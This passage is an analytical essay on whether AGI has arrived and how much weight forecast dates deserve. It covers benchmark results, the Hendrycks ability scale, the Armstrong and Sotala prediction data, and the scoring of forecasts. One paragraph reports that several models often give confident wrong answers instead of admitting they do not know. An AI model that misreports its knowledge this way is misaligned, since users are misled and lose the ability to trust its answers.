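The models can also handle unfamiliar tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games in which a player has to work out the rules by playing. *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese article on the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, reports that it was the first model to score 100%. On the 25 public games, the model needed 64.1% fewer actions than the human baseline. This is evidence against the idea that language models can only repeat what they have memorised.

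### Judgement, intentions and guessing

A researcher also has to decide which questions are worth asking. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

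Other researchers would agree with the preferred proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Guessing would match Fable 5's score about once in 25 attempts, so the best of several models could have reached it by luck. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November and found no improvement. They scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

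The test measures agreement with the researchers, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks when it disagreed with them. Nobody knows whether the proposals the researchers preferred would have led to better research. A commenter in the forum discussion of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought the models had too few resources. These objections are fair, but the researchers still agreed with one another far more often than the models agreed with them.

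*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested a different part of research and found the opposite. The model receives a fixed research problem, designs experiments, and draws conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent runs the experiments. Sherburn measures how much computing a model needs to match the score of the best human expert on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less computing than the experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and each run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. There were only eight tasks, but even at the lower end of the interval, the model needed less computing than the experts.

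The two results are compatible because TasteVal supplies the problem, while TASTE tests whether a system can judge which project is worth doing. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found the same split in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Most people would fail at this too, so the result is much stronger evidence that AI is not yet a superhuman researcher than that it lacks ordinary human ability.

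A more ordinary weakness is misunderstanding what somebody wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user has asked for. The Chinese article on its launch describes a test that ran for seven days without progress. These are early impressions of one model, and other users liked it. But almost every office job involves working out what a manager or customer means, so the weakness matters for any definition based on jobs.

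Models also differ greatly in how often they guess. In autumn 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often models gave a wrong answer, instead of admitting that they did not know, on questions they could not answer correctly. The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, 50% for Opus 5.5, and only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A model that refused every question would score 0%, so a low rate does not prove that a model knows much. But the range suggests that frequent guessing depends on how a company trains its model and can be avoided.

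### An attempt to score AGI

Results like these are hard to combine because each test covers a different ability. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to put them on a single scale in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They identify these abilities using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together.

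The framework covers ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total. A system with full marks in all ten would count as AGI. The examples in the table are typical of the tests.

| Ability | Example | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6% | 10% |
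| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, probability and calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; notice that Napoleon never fought in South Africa | 4% | 4% |
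| Visual processing | Say which flat shape cannot fold into a cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much of a text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

No later scores seem to have appeared. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the previous year's figures. The total has surely risen since then, but the mathematical results described above would not have raised it. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, because the test covers only what an educated adult might know. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 could add at most the three points missing from reasoning, and a model that rarely guesses could gain four for memory retrieval. Together, these gains would raise the total from 57% to 64%. Vision, hearing and speed have probably improved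 as well.

The total score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that rate it would reach 100% early in 2029. Extending each ability separately gives no date, though, because memory storage did not rise at all. A straight line would also miss sudden improvements, such as the jump in reasoning from 0% to 7%.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the equal weights are arbitrary, but other weights would not have changed the conclusion about GPT-5. Its score would have been about 51% if memory storage had counted double, and 63% if it had been left out. They also warn that the total score can be misleading. A system that scored 90% overall but 0% for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia and have to relearn its situation in every conversation.

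Developers get round this by letting models read very long texts, including notes and records of past work. Hendrycks and colleagues think this workaround becomes expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. It has worked better than they expected, since some agents finish a week's work. But METR's tasks are self-contained, so they don't test whether an agent keeps improving for months, as a new employee does. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test lasting memory either, because a player can learn a game in one session and remember nothing of it the next day. Legg pointed to the same weakness in models in December 2025.

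Whether an AI that cannot form lasting memories could have general intelligence depends partly on how the term is defined. After brain surgery in 1953, the American patient Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, but he still scored above average on intelligence tests. Few people would say he lacked general intelligence, yet he needed care for the rest of his life and could not have learned a new profession. An AI with the same problem might deserve to be called intelligent and still fail any definition based on doing people's jobs.

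The framework leaves out physical work. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* describes a version of the underlying theory with 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six of them, including touch, smell and movement, because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors or motors. That is reasonable for AGI, but high-level machine intelligence and the full automation of labour both include physical tasks. No developer appears to have shown a general-purpose robot that can do the work of a plumber or a nurse.

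### The claim that AGI is already here

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues argued in the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that machines already had general intelligence, and they called the evidence clear. The four researchers came from philosophy, linguistics and data science and had debated the question for a year, according to Erika Johnson, who wrote about the article for UC San Diego.

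Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, explains that the definition used by Chen and colleagues requires breadth and depth, but not perfection or universality. Current systems meet it by "reasonable standards", as Daily Nous quotes them in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* No human can match the best people in every field, yet we still consider humans generally intelligent, so it seems unfair to demand more of a machine. Chen and colleagues wrote before the autumn proofs, which strengthen their case for depth.

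The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, disagrees with Chen and colleagues in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. He argues that success on individual tasks, however impressive, is not general intelligence, because the models may only be producing better and better statistical approximations of it. He also argues that Chen and colleagues reached their conclusion by changing what AGI has historically meant.

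If no performance could distinguish an approximation of intelligence from real intelligence, the first objection repeats the dispute over Searle's Chinese room, which forecasters cannot score. The objection is more useful as a prediction that the models will fail on tasks unlike those they were trained on. ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against that prediction, but the difficulty of working out what users want gives it some support.

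The second objection is only partly right. AGI had no fixed meaning to change, since forecasters used the term for years without defining it. But most people who have forecast AGI meant something more demanding than breadth and depth. The LEAP panel's definition requires AGI to outperform a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Chen and colleagues could be right about their own definition without a forecast based on the panel's coming true.

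Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with Bengio, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and others. They have therefore committed themselves to tests that anyone can apply, which few critics of AI had done before. If a system gets full marks, they will find it hard to say that AGI meant something else.

### The views of people who are still waiting

Many people who expect AGI soon agree that it has not arrived. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes a Google DeepMind scale on which a "competent" AGI matches the typical skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks and an "expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile. In its 2025 update, DeepMind still rated current systems as "emerging", one level below competent. These systems know more languages than any person, but the scale also covers skills such as planning and judging one's own work.

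People who hold this view expect the remaining gaps to close quickly. Hassabis said early in 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years, and by October he had shortened this to two or three. Lifland and colleagues gave even earlier dates in November. Such forecasts are reasonable if the gaps in memory and judgement close the way the gap in reasoning mostly did between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but much too early if closing them requires a method that nobody has found.

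People who argue that a new method is necessary usually cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI (2025) asked 475 respondents whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, and 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely". According to van der Weij's summary, 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies.

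TechSpot presents the result as doubt about adding more computing power and data. Someone with that doubt could still expect a new method to produce AGI by 2030. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance by 2047, which left two decades for such methods to appear. AAAI also published its results in March 2025, before GPT-5 and well before AI began solving famous open problems. Some respondents may have changed their minds since then, but the society does not seem to have asked them again.

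The autumn results have not persuaded Marcus. In October he called OpenAI's mathematical system a possible step towards AGI, but thought it might equally have no use outside fields where a program like Lean can check the answer. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI had said too little about its methods for anyone to tell which was true. He had a point, since OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

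After the Riemann proof, Marcus argued that AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), he stresses that Alpöge worked with the models for months, and doubts that current AI could have found the proof alone. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) similarly notes that people still set the agenda and supply the first strategies.

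This shows that the models are not yet independent researchers at the highest level, but not that they fall short of a typical person, who could not have helped Alpöge at all. The argument also applies less well to the October results, most of which took about three hours each of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede raise a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof has to give people insight, which 17.4 million lines of code do not. Mathematicians may well want more from a proof than confirmation that the theorem is true. But the objection concerns the purpose of mathematics, and a proof that gives nobody insight still shows what the system that produced it can do.

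### Verdicts by criterion

The table compares the main criteria with the evidence available in early December 2026. Running the relevant test or publishing the missing data could settle a dispute about the facts, but more testing will not settle a dispute about the criterion itself.

| Criterion | Verdict | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's 1950 forecast (five minutes, average judges) | Met | The criterion: whether a pass shows thinking |
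| Two-hour adversarial Turing test | Unknown | The facts: nobody appears to have staged it |
| Metaculus's "weakly general AI" | Three of four conditions probably met | The facts: the Atari game, and how many exams were in the training data |
| Metaculus's "first general AI system" | Not met | Mainly the criterion: whether building a model car matters |
| Breadth and depth, as Chen and colleagues define them | Met, on their reading | The criterion: whether it asks enough |
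| Full marks on the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues | Not met in 2025, and probably not now | Both: recent scores are missing, and critics may reject the weight on memory |
| DeepMind's "competent AGI" | Not met, by DeepMind's 2025 rating | The facts: models have improved since |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Probably not met | The facts: nobody has run his full test |
| LEAP's AGI (every mainly non-physical occupation) | Not met | Little at present |
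| High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour | Not met | Little at present, because both include physical work |
| Human-like understanding or consciousness | No verdict possible | The criterion: nobody has an agreed test |

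## Why a single date is weak evidence

If people agreed on a criterion for AGI, they could score a forecast, but they still wouldn't know how much to believe it beforehand. That depends on whether people who name dates know something the rest of us don't.

### The 95 dates that Armstrong and Sotala studied

Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the best-known attempt to assess predictions about AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used a database of 257 predictions, which two researchers had compiled by searching the literature back to 1950. Of these, 95 were about when human-level AI would arrive.

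Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. If a forecaster gave a date by which AI was 50% likely, he used that date, and if they gave a range, he took the midpoint. He did not adjust dates for partial AI or superintelligence. A phrase like "within thirty years" could be a range or a deadline, so he judged from the source which was meant.

The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular theories of how people choose their dates. One is that forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected this theory.

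The other theory is that forecasters always put AI about twenty years away, which is soon enough to make their work seem relevant but too late for a wrong forecast to embarrass them during their careers. The forecasts fit this theory better. Of 62 experts, 21 named a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-experts. That is a large share for one ten-year window, though nearly two-thirds of the forecasters named dates outside it. A forecast of 2037 made between 2012 and 2021 would fall within this window.

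Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts' predictions looked just like the non-experts', and also like the 15 predictions that had already failed.

### The error, and what survives it

The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake because, as Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, the published data did not record who was an expert. The 62 "experts" were predictions labelled "expert authority", one of eight labels for how a forecaster had reached a date. The label covered experts who gave no reasons, and apparently also laypeople who relied on experts. Experts who gave reasons ended up among the "non-experts". Ray Kurzweil and at least four other people appeared in both groups.

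Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's field. The last column of the table comes from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the same data.

| Forecasters | Named a date 10–25 years ahead | Named a date over 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
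| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups are tiny (the medians for futurists and others are based on six people each), but their forecasts differ. The medians for the two kinds of researcher are 18 years apart, so someone who trusts the experts still has to choose which group to believe.

The comparison with failed predictions is also flawed, because by 2012 only predictions whose dates had passed could have failed, which favours short forecasts made long ago. Suppose thirty people made predictions in 1990 and another thirty in 2000, and each time ten people predicted AI within ten years, ten within twenty and ten within thirty. By 2012, twenty of the ten-year predictions had failed, ten of the twenty-year ones and none of the thirty-year ones. The failed forecasts were much shorter on average than the full set, even though forecasters' habits hadn't changed.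 AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that if the failures and the full set look the same, as Armstrong and Sotala found, then habits probably did change.

In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, a post with the same title as Grace's, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction but maintained that experts are poor at predicting AI dates. He cited their wide disagreement, the many failed predictions, and psychological research on expertise. People develop good judgement at tasks they repeat often with quick feedback. Someone forecasting AGI is predicting a single event and may wait decades to learn whether they were right.

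These points still hold, but the failed forecasts are weaker evidence than they seem. All 15 failed because nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, which is little evidence about forecasts of later years. The disagreement is better evidence, because if two experts' dates are fifty years apart, at least one must be badly wrong. It has also lasted, and Sarma and colleagues found in 2026 that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different dates.

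AI Impacts edited the database by removing duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person, and adding a few missing predictions, which left 65. For each one, it recorded the earliest year in which the statement implies that AI is more likely than not. The median of those years is 2037, but Armstrong's slightly different method gives a median of 2030 on the same edited data. People who say "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same, but Armstrong's method could put them fifty years apart. So 2037 is arguably the typical public prediction as of about 2015, but the median shifts by seven years depending on how statements are converted into dates.

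### How much hype there was

Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources and found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that did narrow commercial jobs such as configuring computer orders. This history doesn't fit the claim, often made by people who dismiss AI dates, that researchers have been promising thinking machines within twenty years ever since the 1950s.

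Some early forecasters really were optimistic. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion in science by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. But some of the most quoted predictions are unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and suggested that a robot that could barely manage a straight corridor could explore the Moon for months. Minsky later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that human-level AI would take between four and four hundred years, though the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him saying so is from 1981.

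Muehlhauser also doubts that Herbert Simon meant human-level AI when he predicted that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years. Simon went on to say that people would keep their comparative advantage in rough manual work and in services that need face-to-face contact. Muehlhauser's reading seems too generous to Simon, because comparative advantage only means that people would do the jobs where machines were least superior, which doesn't weaken the technical prediction. The context does show that Simon wasn't predicting the end of human employment.

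Famous quotations from the period make AI researchers seem more optimistic than they were. In Donald Michie's 1972 survey, by Muehlhauser's figures, 27% of the computer scientists expected machines to reach adult human intelligence within twenty years, and 42% expected it to take more than fifty. (Müller and Bostrom put the second group at only a quarter.) By contrast, all six public predictions from before 1980 in AI Impacts' data were for less than thirty years ahead, the median distance in the whole set. If early forecasters had been like later ones, the chance of all six falling below the median would have been (1/2)^6, or 1.6%.

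### How far a date should move a belief

Suppose you think AGI is as likely as not to arrive by the end of 2037, and then a researcher tells you it will. How far this should move you depends on the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(the researcher says this, if AGI will arrive by 2037) / P(the researcher says this, if it won't)

When you learn of a forecast, you multiply your odds that it is true by the ratio of the probability that researchers would make it if it were true to the probability that they would make it if it were false. If researchers name a date ten or twenty years ahead whatever the truth is, the ratio is 1 and your odds should not change. If 60% of researchers would make the forecast when it is true and 50% when it is false, the ratio is 1.2. Odds of 1:1 would then become 1.2:1, which raises your probability from 50% to 1.2/2.2, or about 55%. Reaching 75% would take a ratio of 3.

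Nobody has measured how much a forecast date should shift the odds on when AGI will arrive, since that would take many worlds in which AGI arrived at different times. But Armstrong's table suggests that a date may reveal more about the speaker than about AI. AGI researchers named a date 10 to 25 years ahead 54% of the time, and people outside the field did so 13% of the time. Hearing such a date therefore multiplies the odds that the speaker is an AGI researcher rather than an outsider by about four. The samples are small, so this figure is very rough, but few people would claim that a date shifts the odds about AGI by as much.

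Someone can reasonably say "twenty years" every year. If AGI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving in any year, the median is always twenty years away, because 0.966^20 is about one half. AI Impacts makes a similar point, that a reasonable forecast can look the same after time has passed. In that case, a listener who hears only "twenty years" is missing the useful information, which is the 3.4% and where it came from.

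### Why the same dates keep coming up

The dates that reach the public are not a random sample, and AI Impacts (2015) gives several reasons to expect early ones to be over-represented. People are more likely to state a belief if they think others don't share it. Those who expect AGI in ten years worry about it more than those who expect it in a hundred, so they write more. Publishers also prefer alarming books. And if ten people each write a book about the year 2050, the ones who expect AI before then will mention it, while the others may have no reason to.

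Record-keeping adds to the problem. The original database counted the bet between Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor as a prediction by Kurzweil but not by Kapor. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and estimated that these effects together make the typical public date less than a decade too early.

Career choice could matter more. People who are optimistic about AI are more likely to go into AI research, and the most optimistic of those are more likely to work on AGI. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats the gap of roughly two decades between the forecasts of AGI researchers and other AI researchers as an upper limit on the bias among AGI researchers. Part of the gap could instead exist because AGI researchers understand the problem better, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

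Copying makes a few opinions look like many. If ten people independently name 2037 and each forecast has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the combined ratio is 1.2^10, or about 6.2, which raises a probability of 50% to 86%. If nine of them got the date from the tenth, the combined ratio is still 1.2, and the probability rises only to 55%.

| Number of independent sources behind the ten forecasts | Combined ratio | 50% becomes |
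|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 86% |

AI forecasts are nearer the top of this table than their number suggests, because many of them aren't independent. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one set of interviews from 2011 and 2012. Shane Legg traces his 2028 forecast to a book by Kurzweil. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, teams arguing for earlier dates cited Ajeya Cotra's model and the fact that other people's forecasts had moved earlier, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI also fell by 38% as they talked. Discussion made their forecasts less independent, though it may well have improved them.

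The same caution applies to changes in forecasts over time. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and argue that this agreement strengthens the evidence. It does to some extent, but these forecasters were all watching the same language models improve, so their agreement is much better evidence that progress surprised them than that their new dates are right.

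Differing definitions make dates even harder to combine. The 2022 superforecasters had a median of 2060 for "advanced AI", defined by conditions similar to those on Metaculus. In a follow-up survey, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as much. They gave 3.8% for AI that made the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. A newspaper could have reported any of these as the superforecasters' view of when AI will arrive.

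Even changing the form of the question affected the superforecasters' answers, as it does in surveys of researchers. About 26% of them gave AGI at least an even chance of arising by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arise within fifty years, a deadline only two years later.

### Scoring a year and scoring a curve

With a good record, a forecaster could earn a higher likelihood ratio, but a bare year can't build one. A standard way to score a probability is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If you really believe the chance is q but state p, your expected penalty is

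q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on what you say, so the penalty is smallest when p = q. Statisticians call such a rule proper, because the best strategy is to state what you believe.

Published forecasts have put the probability of AGI by the end of 2037 at 10%, 50% and 80%. If AGI has not arrived by then, their Brier scores (squared errors, where lower is better) will be 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. Someone who says only "2037" could deserve any of these scores, because they haven't given a probability. They also haven't said whether they mean "by 2037" or "in 2037", so if AGI arrives in 2034, nobody can check whether they were right.

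A probability curve can be scored at as many dates as we like. Take two invented forecasters who share a median of 2037:

| Chance of AGI by the end of | 2030 | 2033 | 2037 | 2042 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow forecast | 5% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Broad forecast | 25% | 35% | 50% | 65% |

We add up the Brier scores at the four dates for each of three possible outcomes. In the last column, we treat a bare "2037" as a claim of 0% probability before that year and 100% by the end of it.

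| Outcome | Narrow | Broad | "2037" as a certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives in 2031 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| AGI arrives in 2036 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| No AGI by the end of 2042 | 1.10 | 0.86 | 2.00 |

The narrow forecast scores much better than the broad one if AGI arrives close to 2037, and worse otherwise. Their scores differ even before AGI arrives. If there is no AGI by the end of 2033, the narrow forecast has a penalty of 0.04 so far and the broad one 0.19. The bare year, treated as a certainty, has a penalty of zero, because it put no probability on AGI by then. Its final total will be either the best or the worst of the three, because it is scored with a confidence that its author may never have had.

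Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon for the end of 2026, and made the forecast more useful by giving a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. METR's November result was about 40 hours, though on a new set of tasks. If Cotra had given only the 24-hour figure, we could say only that it was too low. With the percentiles, we can also say that Cotra had given about a one-in-five chance to a result at least that high, so the miss was noticeable but not a large one.

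### The forecasters who were too slow

Selection may push public dates earlier, but adding years to every forecast to correct for this would usually have made the forecasts less accurate over the past few years.

The best-designed test is the 2022 tournament, officially the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months. They forecast alone, then in teams, and had incentives both to be accurate and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025, and four of these were about the performance of AI on tests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had put on what actually happened:

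| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups predicted much slower progress than actually occurred. On these four results, the average Brier score is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, both worse than the 0.25 that someone would have scored by answering 50% every time.

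We can also use the likelihood ratio to compare the groups. The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI, but only if the results were independent. Better language models contributed to all four, so it is safer to treat them as little more than one result, with a ratio of perhaps 3, which is still a reason to prefer the experts on AI.

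The experts' longer-range forecasts were also earlier than the superforecasters'. Their median date for advanced AI was 2046, compared with 2060 for the superforecasters. The experts gave it a 5% chance by 2029, and the superforecasters gave it the same chance by 2035. Only nine AI specialists answered the question about advanced AI, and only five answered the one about whether Nick Bostrom would say that AGI exists.

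The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air by 2024, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes a year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

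The tournament was partly meant to show whether accurate short-range forecasters hold particular views about the long run. For the risks the institute asked about, the correlations between accuracy so far and beliefs about catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero. Good scores over three years may not help in deciding whose AGI date to believe either.

Todd did a more recent and less formal check in October 2026, comparing forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. They included his own forecasts from a March 2025 article and from the LEAP panel, which he joined that August. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, experts had underestimated it less, and company heads had mostly been a little too optimistic.

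Some of the misses were large. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI reached 40% a year before that date and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress in most of its measurable predictions, but even it underestimated revenue. It predicted $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

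Todd also quotes the 2024 round of AI Impacts' survey, now published, in which more than 1,000 researchers gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. The year before, researchers had said around 2050, so the forecast moved later even though the event was less than two years away. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

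Todd's check has limits. He chose which forecasts to include, some were loose remarks he never meant as forecasts, and he graded his own work, though strictly. Many of the measures also move together. Todd says he was unsure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last and often guessed halfway between that trend and the earlier one, so one wrong judgement produced several wrong numbers. Not everything went faster than expected, either. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

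Other evidence is more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median survey forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts were also close on most of the other benchmarks. They were clearly too low only on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters expected 62% and AI scored 82%. Benchmarks may also overstate AI's abilities. Naam finds much slower progress on the companies' own research work, so forecasters who underestimated how fast test scores would rise may have been closer to the truth about jobs.

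The verdict on company heads also needs some care. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen. The longest of those delays is only a year, but it means the prediction took three times as long as forecast. If the same factor applied to longer forecasts, Demis Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine, or 2028 to 2035, and a forecast of 2037 made today could mean any year up to 2059. Nobody knows whether the factor does apply to longer forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger, which collects the most prominent predictions and marks them only as hits or misses, shows a much worse record, with one hit out of five settled predictions. But it would count a prediction that came true three months late as a miss, just like one that never came true. The one hit was the Olympiad gold medal, to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

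### Doubting the year without postponing AI

These errors don't make 2037 any more likely than 2032 or 2045, but they are a reason not to treat AGI as distant just because forecasters disagree on the year. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes making that mistake in 2009, when he said that he was radically uncertain about human-level AI and that, for all he knew, it might take thousands of years. In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), he wrote that he had placed the burden of proof only on people who predicted a dramatic change. He had meant to say that he didn't know, but in practice he had guessed that things would stay as they were.

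Aaronson said in 2009 that his uncertainty was "in the exponent", and we can work out what that should have implied. Suppose that he thought AI would take between 10 and 10,000 years and gave equal probability to each tenfold step: 10 to 100 years, 100 to 1,000, and 1,000 to 10,000. From 2009 to 2037 is 28 years, so the chance of AI by 2037 would have been

log₁₀(28/10) / 3 ≈ 15%.

Someone who had really believed there was a one in seven chance of thinking AI within 28 years would have prepared for it. Someone who says "it could be thousands of years" and makes no preparations is acting as if the chance were much lower, and has no more evidence for that than others have for 2037.

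In his defence, Aaronson says that the few people who foresaw the recent progress, especially Kurzweil, also made predictions so absurdly precise that their methods could hardly have been sound. Peter Norvig, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, replied that he shared these doubts about Kurzweil's methods, but that Kurzweil's predictions had turned out better than his own and he had gradually come to lean towards Kurzweil's side. Norvig was judging Kurzweil by a record of many predictions, which is better evidence than any single date in it.

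Doubt about a date is not by itself a reason to move it later, as the two invented forecasts above show. Both have a median of 2037. The broad one, from the less certain forecaster, gives a 25% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2030 and a 35% chance that it has still not arrived by the end of 2042. The narrow one gives 5% and 10%. A reader who trusts the year 2037 less, and has no other evidence, should give more probability to both much earlier and much later dates. To conclude that AGI is decades away, they would need evidence about AI itself, such as an obstacle that current methods can't get past.
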